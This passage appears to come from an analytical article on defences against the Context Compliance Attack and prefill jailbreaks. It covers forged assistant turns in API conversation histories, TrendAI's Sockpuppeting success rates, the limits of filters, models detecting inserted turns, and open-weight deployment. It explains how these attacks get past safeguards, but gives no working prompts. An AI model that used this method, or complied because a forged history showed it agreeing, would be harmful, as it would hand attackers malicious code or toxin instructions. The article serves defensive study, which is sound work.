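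However, these providers make storage optional and still let developers supply the conversation history themselves. OpenAI still shows developers how to build a conversation from alternating user and assistant messages. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* explains that developers using the older Chat Completions interface have to manage the history themselves. Google lets developers send the entire history with each request and also fully supports its older interface. An attacker with API access can therefore choose a format that accepts a forged turn.

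Stored conversations can still protect an application from its own users. If a shop builds a customer service chatbot and keeps the history on its own server or the provider's, customers can only type new messages, so they can't forge a turn, although the shop's programmers still could. This is probably the most useful form of Microsoft's advice today, because a developer can follow it without waiting for the provider to act.

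Providers have also adopted cryptographic protection, but mainly for hidden reasoning. Anthropic returns it in signed blocks, and OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning items by default. Ordinary replies have no such protection. An assistant message in Anthropic's API needs only a role and content, which can be plain text. The difference makes commercial sense because developers have good reasons to write sample replies, but hardly any to write a model's private reasoning. Providers also want to keep competitors from copying that reasoning, according to Panfilov and colleagues.

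Anthropic applies something close to Microsoft's proposal in one narrow case. When a model starts an answer and then refuses, the API can issue a token for retrying the request on another model. The developer may attach the partial answer to the retry, even if the second model normally rejects prefills. The token is valid for five minutes and only for the same organization and request, and Anthropic rejects a retry that doesn't match. So a provider can check that visible assistant text is genuine, at least over a short period.

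### Why blocking prefills is not enough

Several providers have blocked a related attack, prefilling the model's next reply. TrendAI's *Sockpuppeting*, published in April 2026 by the security company Trend Micro, reports a test of this attack. The researchers made 420 attempts per model, using 14 variants of the attack to request malicious code or the application's confidential instructions. They say they tested 11 models, but their results table lists ten.

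The attack succeeded on all seven listed models that accepted prefills, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the other three, the API rejected the request before it reached the model. Two of these were the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers used through Amazon's Bedrock service. Bedrock requires the last message to come from the user, and this protection would disappear if someone ran the same models on a server without that rule.

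These percentages count single attempts, unlike Microsoft's, and they measure a different attack. TrendAI recommends rejecting any request whose last message has the assistant role. This stops prefills but not CCA, because a CCA request ends with the user's "yes" and the forged reply is the message before it.

TrendAI's test gives some reason to worry about those earlier turns. The most successful variants overall combined a prefill with a fabricated assistant turn in which the model had agreed to cooperate. TrendAI didn't test these turns without the prefill, so their separate contribution is unknown.

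### Filters

Microsoft also recommends input and output filters, such as those on Azure, as an extra layer of defence. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks text for prohibited material. An output filter can check the finished answer without reading the conversation, so a forged history doesn't help an attacker get instructions for making a toxin past it.

An input filter is less certain to help because it can catch CCA only if it reads the assistant turns as well as the user's harmless "yes".

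Filters can miss attacks and block harmless requests, so their value depends on how often they do each. Microsoft gives no error rates for Azure's filters against CCA. TrendAI tested GPT-4o through Azure and succeeded in only 1.4% of attempts, but it doesn't report whether the filters were on, so the low rate can't be attributed to them.

Tests of other filters suggest that filtering stops some jailbreaks but not all. Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, tried 100 jailbreak prompts on Llama 3 8B, and 54% succeeded without protection. Three filtering toolkits cut the success rate to between 16% and 28%. The most effective one also wrongly flagged 63% of harmless requests, which would make it useless in most products. Gupta was promoting a rival defence and tested neither CCA nor Azure's filters, so the numbers are only a rough guide. They do support Microsoft's choice to present filters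 as an additional layer rather than a solution.

### Training models to notice forged turns

A model that recognized forged turns could protect itself even if the provider checks nothing. The best evidence on whether models can do this comes from a June 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms in their main test, but it missed about nine in ten fabricated earlier turns, the kind CCA uses.

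Opus 4.5 did better with the strongest prompting the team tried, detecting 95% of insertions into its reasoning. But warning models in advance that text might have been inserted also produced more false alarms on genuine conversations. Detection fell when the inserted text imitated the model's own replies, which an attacker could also try.

False alarms could become a serious problem if developers trained models to detect messages they didn't write. In one of the team's tests on programming tasks, the later Claude Opus 4.6 labelled nearly everything as not its own, including most of its own successful work. A model like that might abandon a long task because it treated its earlier work as unreliable. It might also reject sample exchanges that developers legitimately write.

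Wang and colleagues measured an ability that models already have, but didn't test a way to train it. Developers could also train a simpler behaviour, refusing dangerous material whatever the history contains, as Llama 2 did in Microsoft's tests. Such a model could still accept a developer's harmless examples if, unlike Llama 2, it didn't tend to refuse too much else.

### Open-weight models

A person who runs a model on their own computer can remove or skip any check around it, including filters and signature checks. According to TrendAI, common programs for running open-weight models, such as Ollama and vLLM, don't restrict the order of messages by default. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still apply all these defences to its customers' requests, as Bedrock's rule on prefills shows.

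For users who have the model's weights, Microsoft suggests changing the model to process signatures as part of its input and reject any history with an invalid one. But the model's replies are produced on the user's machine, so something on that machine has to hold the key and sign them. A user who controls the machine could extract the key, make the signing program approve a forged turn, or modify the model to ignore signatures. Secure hardware might make this harder, but the developer would then be distributing a locked device instead of an open model.

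Gupta's defence builds signatures into a model's input by giving every token (a word or part of a word) a keyed tag that records its source and level of trust. It then restricts which tokens can influence one another. Gupta reports that the defence stopped every attack in the tests but increased the response time from about 4.4 to 9.2 seconds. The claim needs independent checking, because the restriction as printed blocks influence in the opposite direction from the one the paper's proof requires.

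The design would not solve Microsoft's problem. Gupta assumes that the attacker can't reach the server or the secret key, but someone running an open-weight model controls the server and would hold the key. The design also doesn't address attacks within a single level of trust, such as CCA, where the same person supplies both the forged offer and the "yes".
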